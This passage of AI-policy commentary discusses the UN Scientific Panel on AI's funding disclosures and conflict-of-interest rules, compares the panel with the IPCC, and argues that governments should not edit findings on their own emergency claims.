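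Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* makes a complaint that is easier to check. The preliminary report names the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or make clear how the panel manages its members' own interests. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces part of the problem to the panel's founding document. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the document did not say how the panel would set its rules of procedure. The UN's climate panel (the IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart left their rules, including those on conflicts of interest, to a meeting of all member states.

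Involving every government can weaken a body's independence. According to Tech Policy Press, the IPCC's worst independence problem is that governments approve the summary of its reports line by line. Governments could reasonably agree on an AI verifier's conflict-of-interest rules years before an emergency, but a government that has made an emergency claim should have no power to edit the finding on it.
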